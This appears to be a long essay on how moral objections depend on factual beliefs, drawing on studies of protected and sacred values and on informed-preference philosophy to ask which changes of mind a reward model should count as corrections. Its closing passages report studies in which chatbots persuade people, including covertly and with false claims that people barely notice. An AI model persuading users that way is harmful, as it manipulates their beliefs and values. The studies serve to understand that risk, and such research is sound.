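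People may also resist a stipulation because accepting it looks disloyal. In another study from the same chapter, Tetlock classified students as pro-choice, pro-life or ambivalent and asked them to judge politicians. Some politicians denied that abortion involved any trade-off, some admitted one and said they were unsure of the answer, and others explained at length why both sides had a point. Politicians with more complex explanations got less trust and respect from their own side and little credit from the other. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred politicians who gave complex explanations.

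An opponent of kidney sales who says "I would accept them if nobody got hurt" sounds like the politicians who lost their own side's trust. Ana might insist that somebody always gets hurt just to avoid conceding that. Anonymity should reduce this pressure, but not for someone who would feel disloyal even in private.

Real evidence avoids some of the strangeness of a hypothetical, but people can criticise a study's methods, which they can't do with a stipulated fact. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both reported becoming more sure of their original view.

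### When beliefs follow values

The death penalty readers already had a moral view, which seems to have influenced what they accepted as fact. Liu and Ditto studied this influence directly in 2013. In both invented dilemmas and real controversies, the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less benefit and the more harm they expected from it. Moral and factual views matched more closely among people with stronger moral convictions and among those who thought they knew a lot about the topic.

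Causation could run in either direction in these correlations, since people may condemn an act because they expect harm. In their final study, Liu and Ditto therefore gave people essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about its good or bad consequences, yet they changed readers' beliefs about both. So a moral argument can change factual beliefs, at least in the short term and on this subject.

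Carla may therefore say that payment is 80% likely to exploit the poor when her real objection is to the sale. If she accepts the stipulation that safeguards work and still refuses, the experiment shows that her refusal does not depend on that forecast. But if her objection to the sale also makes her doubt the safeguards, her answers will match those Ana would give if Ana honestly thought the safeguards would fail.

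However, a person who replaces each lost reason with a new one isn't necessarily rationalising. Suppose another opponent shares Ana's fear of exploitation and Dov's fear for free donation, and expects a loss of 8 from each. With a benefit of 6, payment scores −10. If safeguards reduce the expected loss from exploitation to 1, payment still scores −3, and she will now give free donation as her reason. If evidence then removes most of that fear too, the score rises to +4. An interviewer who stopped after the first change would expect her to end up dumbfounded, still opposed to payment but out of reasons, although both of her reasons were real and the evidence would have changed her mind.

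### Measuring whether the stipulation worked

The simplest check is to ask people to estimate the chance of exploitation before and after they read about the safeguards, and again while supposing that the safeguards work. An open-ended question about what they pictured can reveal harms that the researcher forgot to exclude.

| | Drops the objection | Keeps the objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the stipulation** | The objection probably depended on that fact | The objection rests on an end or on some other fact |
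| **Doubts the stipulation** | Something else changed the answer, such as a wish to please the researcher | The answer doesn't separate Ana from Ben |

Researchers could exclude everyone who doubted the stipulation and analyse the rest, but this can badly distort the result. Suppose there are 50 opponents like Ana and 50 like Carla. Because beliefs follow values, only 10 of the Carlas accept that the safeguards work, compared with 40 of the Anas. Of these 50 believers, 80% drop their objection. That figure would be wrong for opponents as a whole, since only half of them object because of exploitation. The same concern applies to any finding about people who truly accept that modified food or the siblings' act is harmless.

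It is better to keep all the participants in the analysis, assign the stipulation at random, and compare how far it moves their beliefs with how far it moves their choices. Economists call this an instrumental variable design. Suppose Ana gives the researcher's figure a weight of 50%. Her estimate of the chance of exploitation falls from 80% to 45%, and the score for payment implied by her choices rises from −2 to +1.5. Since a fall of 35 percentage points raises her score by 3.5, certain exploitation must lower it by 10. That estimate is correct even though she only half believed what she was told. Extending the line to a zero chance of exploitation gives a score of +6, so she would support payment if it were harmless. Ben's score stays at −2 however much his estimate falls.

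The method assumes that the stipulation affects choices only by changing the belief the researcher measured. If a description of safeguards also makes payment sound respectable, the ratio will be wrong. To check for this, the researcher can give another group an equally reassuring description that doesn't change the chance of exploitation, such as a promise of efficient paperwork. A further group could read a purely moral essay like Liu and Ditto's. If this group's estimates of the chance of exploitation change, people's values are influencing some of the beliefs they report.

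Small rewards for accurate forecasts, such as a prize for predicting the results of a real pilot scheme, give people a reason to report what they expect instead of what suits their side. They work poorly for someone who, like Baccelli's political expert, cares so much about the result that the prize means little once the result is known.

When a researcher pools many people's answers, the ratio mainly describes the people whose beliefs changed most. A researcher can't calculate it for someone whose forecast never changes. That may be true of Dov, who is certain that payment would end free donation. Baron and Leshner tried to weaken this kind of certainty with counterexamples.

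## Whether protected values shift

People who say that no benefit could justify an action may not have thought of any very large benefits. Baron and Leshner compared them to someone who agrees that all apples are red without thinking of exceptions. If the comparison is right, some refusals should weaken when a researcher asks people to think harder, without telling them anything new. With fact questions, a dropped objection counts as a sign that the objection rested on a belief. That sign is less reliable if people also drop objections after a moment's reflection, a change of wording or a remark about their neighbours.

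### Thinking of exceptions

In their first experiment, Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as buying clothes sewn by children and removing dying patients' organs without consent. In 57% of cases, the students called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would make it acceptable, and they managed this about half the time. Even so, they withdrew only 10% of their absolute refusals.

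Someone who describes an exception but keeps the rule may think the exception is too rare to matter. The third experiment therefore gave 44 people a longer list of answers, including that an action is wrong as a general rule but allows exceptions. When they named no condition under which an action was acceptable, they were asked to think of a specific real case in which it would be. They found one for 34% of these values. They then stopped protecting 40% of the values with a case and 5% of those without one.

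The gap between 40% and 5% is large, but participants themselves determined which values fell into each group. Someone who already half doubted her refusal to allow lead water pipes would find an exception more easily, and would also be more likely to answer differently the second time. People also began to protect some values the questionnaire had not challenged, so protection across all values fell only from 57% to 54%, which was not a significant change.

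The fourth experiment dealt with this problem. Baron and Leshner divided 63 people into four groups by birthday and asked them to think of exceptions for all eight actions on a list, the first four, the last four, or none. Among people asked about only half the actions, protection fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and went from 46% to 47% for the rest. Since the researchers chose which actions to challenge, this is much better evidence that looking for exceptions weakens protection. The effect also did not spread to the unchallenged actions, so finding an exception for endangered fish, for example, did not make people less absolute about child labour.

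The instructions may have contributed to the drop by suggesting that people could perhaps imagine a large enough benefit if they tried. Participants looked for exceptions to 51 protected answers. In 18 cases they found none, and they never changed their minds in those cases. They found an exception in the other 33 and gave up protection in 17 of them. In 20 of the 33, they would sacrifice a good only to save more of the same good, such as one species to save several. People tolerate such tragic trade-offs anyway, so many of these participants might still have refused money. Baron and Leshner suspected that their own earlier questions, which described such trades, had suggested these exceptions to participants.

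The exceptions people give could help to tell Carla from Dov. If asked what would justify paying for kidneys, Carla might eventually say "a million lives", a benefit large enough to outweigh her objection. Dov might say "a country where nobody donates for free", a condition that would make his objection pointless. Baron and Leshner put exceptions that named a condition into a mixed category, which contained only 4 of the 33. But they had asked for benefits, so people like Dov had little reason to mention conditions.

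### When protected values collide

A person with two protected values will eventually have to choose between them. In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined being president of the United States and judged cuts to ten programmes, including famine relief, enforcing laws against sweatshops, and recording Native American languages before they disappear. They then considered pairs of programmes, at least one of which might have to be cut. Baron and Leshner compared pairs in which the person protected both programmes with pairs in which the person protected neither, but only 32 people had enough pairs of each kind for this comparison.

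| Answer | Both protected | Neither protected |
|---|---|---|
| One programme should take priority | 53% | 57% |
| Both should lose something | 35% | 45% |
| It would be wrong to cut one to spare the other | 34% | 15% |
| Choices like this can always be avoided | 23% | 12% |

The first two differences were not significant, so people settled conflicts between protected values in much the same way as other conflicts. In two-thirds of these cases, they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either programme for the other.

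They may still have regarded the programme they cut as protected. Atran recounts that Abraham Lincoln put national unity ahead of abolition early in the American Civil War, although he believed he had a sacred duty to end slavery. Later he refused Confederate offers to rejoin the Union with slavery intact. His priorities changed with the course of the war, but he did not need to abandon either value. A learner that observed only his early choices would have underestimated his commitment to abolition.

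When people protected both programmes, they answered about twice as often that such choices can always be avoided, which is a claim about the world. Their answer could be wishful thinking, or they could be right that these particular conflicts are rare. Some of the protected values in this experiment also rested on forecasts. Baron and Leshner counted a programme as protected if the person thought that any cut, even an acceptable one, would lead down a slippery slope to unacceptable ones. Someone who refuses for that reason is closer to Dov than to Carla.

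### Small and unlikely violations

Anyone who gives a loss infinite weight should refuse even a tiny risk of it. To test whether people do this, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to decide, as regulators, whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The researchers classed a person as having a protected value in a given case if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

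| Chance of harm, with the benefit certain | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with a protected value were much more cautious, but when the risk was smallest they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases. Perhaps they treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as no chance at all. That is reasonable for a single decision and harder to defend as a policy. If regulators took 10 million independent risks of this size, the chance of at least one harm would be

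$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx 0.63$$

In the last experiment, 52 people judged risks of 1 to 125 violations, such as painful dolphin deaths or acts of racial discrimination. Those with protected values accepted the smallest risk of a single violation more than half the time. The number of violations affected their judgments about as much as it did for values they didn't protect. This conflicts with Baron and Spranca's finding that people with protected values say the amount doesn't matter.

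The layout of the questionnaire probably encouraged this sensitivity. Participants saw all 16 combinations of number and probability in one table, and the program did not let them rate a worse combination more favourably than a better one, so any variation in their answers had to look like sensible concern for numbers. Participants also accepted violations of their protected values more often if they rated these risks first (36% of the time) than if they had just declared which values were absolute (18%).

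Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They proposed that researchers measure people's trade-offs at small amounts and probabilities and extrapolate to larger ones. Suppose Carla accepts a 1-in-10-million risk of one kidney sale in return for a benefit of 0.001. If she multiplies losses by their probabilities, her loss from a sale is at most 0.001/10⁻⁷ = 10,000, so she should accept a sale that is certain to happen for any benefit greater than that. But if she ignores all risks below one in a million and refuses all larger ones, the figure of 10,000 is meaningless, because she would refuse that sale whatever the benefit. Baron and Leshner left open whether people would accept extrapolating from their own answers in this way.

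### The same trade in other words

Baron and Leshner's participants had to come up with their own exceptions, whereas politicians and campaigners often give people arguments for making one. People who condemn a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone presents it as routine or tragic, which is why Tetlock called the boundaries of the thinkable "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

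Suppose a government wants to give kidney donors $20,000. It could call the money a price, which is taboo. It could call it compensation for pain and lost work, which sounds like the repayment of expenses that the WHO already allows. Or it could stress that patients die while they wait, which makes the choice tragic. If Carla rejects the price but accepts the compensation, she may have decided that this payment is not really a sale. Her view of what counts as selling would then have changed, but not her rule against selling organs. But if she hadn't realised that patients die while they wait, the tragic description also gives her new information.

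*Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias"* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) examines how people revise their judgments when a dilemma is reframed, including from taboo to tragic and back. The "positivity bias" is a tendency to revise judgments more readily in a favourable direction. This would help explain why people can come to accept a proposal they first condemned when it is redescribed as tragic.

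Wording can change moral judgments even when the facts stay the same. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same outcome positively or negatively, for instance as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each version, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average. This means a random person who saw the more favourable version would judge the act more favourably than a random person who saw the other about 64% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because McDonald and colleagues found signs that journals had published too few null results. Wording mattered less to those of Tanner and Medin's participants who had many protected values.

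A frame can also change how firmly people hold a view without changing which side they are on. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested messages against new technologies. In their third study, 1,015 Americans read about an algorithm that companies use to choose job applicants. One group read only a neutral description. Another also read that the algorithm was biased, harmful and immoral, and a third read that it was expensive and inefficient.

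Both messages turned people against the algorithm, by 0.78 standard deviations for the moral message and 0.67 for the practical one. But the moral message made people more likely to connect their view with their core beliefs about right and wrong (by 0.55 standard deviations), while the practical message made them less likely to (by 0.20). Two earlier studies, with 2,151 and 1,590 participants, found the same pattern with smaller effects, though the drop after the practical message was only marginally significant in the first.

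The participants then played a bargaining game for real money against someone with the opposite view. They chose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and struck a deal only if both players picked the same one. People who had read the moral message conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the neutral group. Those who had read about costs conceded about as much as the neutral group.

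A reward model trained on votes about the algorithm would not detect that one group of opponents had become less willing to bargain. The same could happen with votes on paying for kidneys if one campaign described payment as an insult to the body and another described it as a waste of public money.

However, the moral message also contained a real example of the harm it described, and some readers may have learned from it that hiring algorithms can discriminate. An objection to discrimination can feel deeply moral and still depend on a fact about the software, so these readers might accept a fairer algorithm. Most people also have no long-standing views on hiring algorithms, so the experiment is better evidence of how moral convictions begin than of how old ones weaken.

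### What other people think

Social pressure is a harder test for values that people have held for years. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) studied 30 men of Pakistani origin in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. For each man, the researchers selected six sacred values and six others, on subjects such as Kashmir and caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. The men rated their willingness to fight and die on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 6.6 for the sacred values and 3.8 for the others.

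The researchers then showed each man invented figures, which they presented as the average ratings given by Barcelona's Pakistani community. When the community seemed 2 points less willing to fight than he was, the man tended to lower his own rating. They found no sign that this effect was weaker for sacred values, even though the men reported more outrage at the community's lukewarm answers about those values.

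The men had not given up the values. Hamid and colleagues point out that former extremists more often lose the motivation to fight for their beliefs than the beliefs themselves. The experiment could hardly have shown a change in the values, because the researchers counted a value as sacred only if the man refused all material offers for it and seemed unmoved by social influence. They had already classed any value he would have dropped to please his community as non-sacred.

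The lower ratings may also have been a sensible response to the false figures. A man who believes that few others will fight has a practical reason to stay at home, because he would achieve less than he would alongside thousands. His willingness to fight would then be instrumental, even if he values the cause as an end.

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, studied whether social influence affects sacred status itself. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Palestinians, randomly divided into five groups. One group thought about the conflict in general. The other four each considered either Palestinian support for or Israeli opposition to one national claim, which was either the refugees' right of return or sovereignty over Palestinian airspace and borders. Everyone then ranked eight values by importance and, in another part of the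 survey, said whether Palestinians could ever compromise on them.

Between 78% and 86% ruled out any compromise on the right of return, Jerusalem and sovereignty. The reminders did not significantly change how many people held sovereignty or the right of return sacred, but they seemed to affect how highly people ranked sovereignty. The scores below show how many places above the average of the other seven values people ranked sovereignty, so a negative score means they ranked it below that average.

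| View of sovereignty | Conflict in general | Palestinian support | Israeli opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacred | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| Not sacred | −1.93 | −0.97 | −0.59 |

Sheikh and colleagues concluded that sacred values are relatively immune to social influence, but the evidence for this is thin. Only about 16% of the sample, roughly 38 people in each group, did not hold sovereignty sacred. Reminders about the right of return also raised these people's ranking of sovereignty, by about 0.8 places. Either any mention of a national claim has this effect, or the 38 or so people in the comparison group happened to rank sovereignty unusually low. The reminders also gave Palestinians no new information, since everyone already knew that other Palestinians felt strongly about the claims and that Israelis rejected them. No group heard that its own side was ready to compromise, which is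 the message most likely to test a sacred value.

The second study in the same paper suggests how such values last. Sheikh and colleagues asked 555 Palestinian adolescents when refugees would be able to return to their former lands. Of those who held the right of return sacred, 17% answered "never", compared with 26% of the others. Among those who expected a return, those who held the right sacred expected it in about 16 years and the others in about 21, though this difference was only marginally significant. Both groups knew equally well how long ago the refugees had left, so the difference concerned the future. A person who expects success within 16 years has more reason to hold out than one who expects none, and will not find out until then whether the forecast was right.

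### Months and generations

Rehren (2020) observed in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that researchers have often assumed moral judgments are stable but have seldom tested this. Most available studies follow people for months at best. After six months, Hamid and colleagues asked 18 of their 30 participants the questions about sacredness again. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.90, which corresponds to about 95% of the values keeping their status, close to the 96.4% consistency that Berns and colleagues found among American participants. Both samples were small, and Hamid and colleagues had picked each man's highest-ranked sacred values, which were presumably the least likely to change.

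Luttrell and Togans (2020) compared the stability of moral and other attitudes in five studies on 19 topics, measuring each attitude twice, between two days and two months apart. In the first study, 454 students rated alcohol twice, about two months apart, and said how far their attitude reflected their core moral beliefs. Among students who saw a strong moral basis, each extra point on the first rating predicted 0.83 extra points on the second, compared with 0.67 among those who saw little moral basis. When the five studies were combined, attitudes with a stronger moral basis were more stable, but the size of the effect depended on the topic.

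The question about core moral beliefs does not separate ends from means. A student who condemns alcohol because she thinks it ruins families would probably call her attitude moral, even though it depends on a belief about alcohol's effects. She might also seem immovable only because people have used the wrong kind of argument. Luttrell and Togans describe an earlier experiment in which people whose attitudes were based more on morality were more resistant to practical arguments but not to moral ones.

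No survey has followed the same people long enough to see a taboo disappear, but historians can compare generations. In the early 19th century, many Americans thought it immoral to insure a life. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* quotes a typical critic, who accused insurers of "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". In *Human Values and the Market* (1978), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer attributed people's reluctance to buy life insurance largely to a value system that condemned putting a material value on death. Distrust of the insurers does not explain it, because they had a clean record and paid what they promised.

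Opponents also had more practical objections. Religious traditionalists thought people should trust providence to look after their families, and some critics feared that insurance policies would encourage murder. The critic who complained about commerce sounds like Carla. The fear of murder is a forecast, like Ana's fear of exploitation, and decades of insured people dying of natural causes could have weakened that fear.

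Life insurance is now a respectable way to provide for a family. Zelizer's book *Morals and Markets* (1979), as Princeton Alumni Weekly summarises it, attributes this to changing attitudes to death, money and family. Buyers came to see a policy as a duty to their children, whereas their grandparents had seen it as a gamble on a life. This resembles Tetlock's reframing, but over a century, and we can't tell how much of the change came from the reframing rather than from experience with insurance.

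We also can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose 80% of an older generation and 30% of a younger one think life insurance is immoral. When younger people have replaced half of the older ones, opposition will have fallen from 80% to 55%, even if nobody's values changed.

Societies can also acquire taboos. Zelizer cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who traced a shift from believing that a human life could be given a monetary value to believing that life is above any price. Slavery lost its moral acceptance as part of that change. A reward model trained on one generation's choices could therefore be wrong about the next, treating a fading taboo as permanent or a future taboo as an ordinary preference.

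### What a stable answer can show

Suppose a researcher asks an opponent of kidney payments the same question twice, six months apart, and gets the same refusal. At the start, the researcher thinks it equally likely that the opponent resembles Carla or Dov. People like Carla repeat their answer 98% of the time, with the rest changing it through carelessness or mood. People like Dov are just as careless, but there is also a 4% chance that they come across convincing evidence that payment leaves free donation intact, and then drop their objection. They therefore repeat their answer 0.98 × 0.96 = 94% of the time. After the second refusal, the probability that the opponent resembles Carla is

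$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.94} \approx 0.51$$

The second refusal, six months after the first, raised the probability by one percentage point. It would have been more informative if the researcher had shown the opponent strong evidence about free donation between the two interviews. If only 20% of people like Dov would still refuse after seeing that evidence, a second refusal would raise the probability to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.20), or 83%. How much we can learn from a stable answer depends on what happened to the person's beliefs between interviews, which panel studies rarely record.

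If Carla, the opponent, accepts payment at the second interview, the researcher still can't conclude that her first refusal was based on a belief. She might have thought of an exception, or heard someone describe the money as compensation.

Dov may never see evidence on whether paying for kidneys would destroy free donation, because nobody can run the necessary trial where payment is illegal. As long as enough voters share his certainty, the ban will remain and his forecast will go untested, and he will look as steadfast as Carla in every survey.

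## Which changes of mind count as corrections

Ana, who fears exploitation, scores legal payment for kidneys at 6 − 0.8 × 10 = −2. Suppose that after a month of talking to friends, doctors and a chatbot, she votes as though her score were +1. Any of three changes could explain this.

| What changed | Before | After | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely she thinks exploitation is | 80% | 50% | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 |
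| How bad she thinks exploitation is | 10 | 6.25 | 6 − 0.8 × 6.25 = +1 |
| How much she values the transplants | 6 | 9 | 9 − 0.8 × 10 = +1 |

A fall in her estimate to 50% corrects an error only if 50% is closer to the truth. If exploitation is really 90% likely, someone has misled her. The other two changes look like changes in her values, but they may also come from learning something. For example, she may have met a dialysis patient and understood for the first time what a transplant would spare him. A learner that acts for Ana must decide whether to follow her old score or her new one, and it can't determine which from her votes.

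### What a better-informed person would want

The usual standard is informed preference. The economist John Harsanyi (1977) distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour reveals, which may rest on factual errors. True preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed and in a fit state to choose. A reward model fitted to votes learns manifest preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979) considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts.

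Peter Railton (1986) turned the informed person into an adviser. On his account, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you, considering your present situation, would want you to want it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) examines this account and uses the case of an uneducated labourer to explain why an adviser is needed. The labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but the labourer wouldn't necessarily benefit from trying to prove one.

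Most of these theories concern a person's own good, so using them to assess votes about other people's kidneys goes beyond their original scope. This still gives sensible results in the simplest cases. If Dov is wrong about free donation, his informed self would drop his refusal, and dropping it would be a correction. If a campaign wore down Carla's objection to the sale without telling her anything new, her change of mind would not be a correction.

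In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should consult desires people don't actually have. He compared this to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would already be right. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of the option they are judging. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best can have them cleanse their palate between flavours without knowing in advance which flavour should win. This reply suits preference learning because it gives a reason to discount Dov's vote without assuming that legal payment is right. Dov is voting against a market that he expects to end free donation, and the real market might not end it.

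### An adviser who has lived every life

Full information includes much more than the truth about free donation. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, argued that the idea is incoherent, because to compare two lives properly the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it, and nobody can occupy both points of view at once. Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, contrasts a choice between ice creams with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but each of these lives takes a different sort of person to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

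Norlin answers that Rosati shows only how hard such an adviser is to imagine. The objections also apply only to full information, and a milder standard could be what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. That standard is enough for Dov, who needs one result about donation rates. It may not be enough for Ana, because whether a sale exploits a poor seller could depend partly on what it is like to be that poor, which she may be unable to know.

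Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may no longer be the person whose values were in question. A tactless woman's adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to grasp how her remarks hurt them. If the woman lacks empathy, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-lover would order. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals of who they want to be are part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser's wishes reflect something she already cares about. Rosati allowed that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek it.

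Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. It would be unreasonable for the original person to convert merely because the informed self did. Shemmer therefore requires that the informed self be able to justify its advice, at least in principle, to someone the original person has good reason to trust. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent instead would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

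The conversion case suggests that a learner should apply a stricter test and count a change of mind as a correction only if accurate information, combined with values the person already had, supports it. Evidence that free donation survives supports Dov's change of mind in this way. If the same evidence put Carla in a generous mood and she stopped minding the sale for that reason, it would have caused her change of mind without supporting it.

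David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, and may want different things as a result. A table of deaths on the waiting list and a film about one dying patient could have very different effects on Ben, who dislikes organ sales but would accept a sale if the benefit were large enough. A researcher could use several presentations and count a change of mind as a correction only if it appears with all of them. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also discard anything true that Ben could learn only from the film.

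### Ends that change while people look for means

These replies all assume that people's ends stay fixed as they learn new facts. The American philosopher John Dewey rejected this assumption in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), arguing that people learn what an end is worth by working out what it would take to reach it. He used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Someone who judged the pork entirely apart from the means of getting it would find nothing absurd in this.

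Henry Richardson developed a related view in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He argues that people often reason about an end by specifying it, or replacing a vague version with a more definite one. Suppose someone asks Ben whether refunding a donor's lost wages counts as selling a kidney, a question he has never considered. After thinking about what donors give up, he decides that he objects to profit, so he accepts a $5,000 refund and still rejects a $20,000 fee. If his old objection didn't settle whether refunds were acceptable, he had no error to correct and no settled view for anyone to alter, so we couldn't draw a sharp line between correction and influence.

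The strongest answer is that a person's ends can change over time while their answers on any given day still depend on some facts and not others. Lamb's villagers wanted houses as well as pork, so we can explain with an ordinary utility function why burning down houses is a bad way to cook, without changing either end. Ben's case is harder, but he too revised his objection by drawing on other things he cared about and on beliefs about what donors lose. We can ask whether he would keep his new view if he learned the truth about what donors lose. For example, he might have changed his mind because someone told him falsely that most donors lose their jobs. If he would go back to rejecting refunds on learning that this was false, his revision rested on an error.

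This answer does not classify every change of mind as either a change of ends or a corrected belief about means. If Ben would keep his revision given accurate information, the learner should record a more detailed end, without treating his earlier view as a mistake. But Dewey and Richardson give no reason to doubt the distinction in Dov's case, where only a forecast changes and the value he protects stays the same.

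### Arguments from a chatbot

We can apply this test to the many real changes of mind that now happen in conversations with AI systems. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A person who believes a chatbot's false statistic may not be able to tell whether they were persuaded or manipulated.

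*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who chatted about a non-political topic.

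| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

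Most of the persuasive effect seems to have come from information. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were just as persuasive as the slowed-down AI.

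But this information did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether more claims make people more likely to meet an argument that suits them, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, someone could change their mind without relying on any particular fact, and the change would not meet the test for a correction.

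The changes also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People also forget true facts, so fading does not prove that the original changes were mistakes. But a learner that recorded answers right after the conversation would have greatly overestimated the lasting change in people's views.

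Conspiracy theories offer a cleaner test because they are beliefs about facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, reduced conspiracy belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the system that tried to persuade. Telling participants about the attempt to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. Evidence probably caused these changes of mind, and most people who abandoned a false theory had corrected an error.

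Political views may depend more on trust in the speaker. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy issues. Some participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation. People who discount an argument after learning that its source had an agenda may be responding sensibly, since true facts chosen to favor one side can leave a false impression.

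Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

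Secrecy clearly did not make persuasion powerful. But the conditions differed in how much persuasion people received as well as in how open it was, since people may seldom raise an economic policy with a chatbot, while the open conversation was entirely about one. Both treatments argued for a position, so the difference in averages doesn't show whether facts, emphasis or pressure changed people's minds.

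### A change of emphasis

A chatbot can influence people without arguing for anything. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with language models shifted people's opinions even when the models had no instructions to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) looked for a similar effect on values. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay.

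Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma, three-quarters of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as a thinking partner, without advocating any values or recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

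Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 6. This was mainly because they valued success and power more highly. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Participants' ratings of the models, including how much they trusted them, did not reliably predict who had shifted.

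Pressure probably doesn't explain the changes, since the models had instructions not to take sides. New facts are also unlikely, because the models had only the information in the dilemma, although a conversation could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. Emphasis is therefore the most plausible cause. However, the conversations also added a median of 3.7 minutes to the task, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time.

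A participant who cares more about careers for fifteen minutes hasn't corrected an error, and she hasn't necessarily been manipulated either. But if a developer collected her preferences just after the conversation, a reward model would record the temporary emphasis as part of her values.

### When a system gains by changing its user

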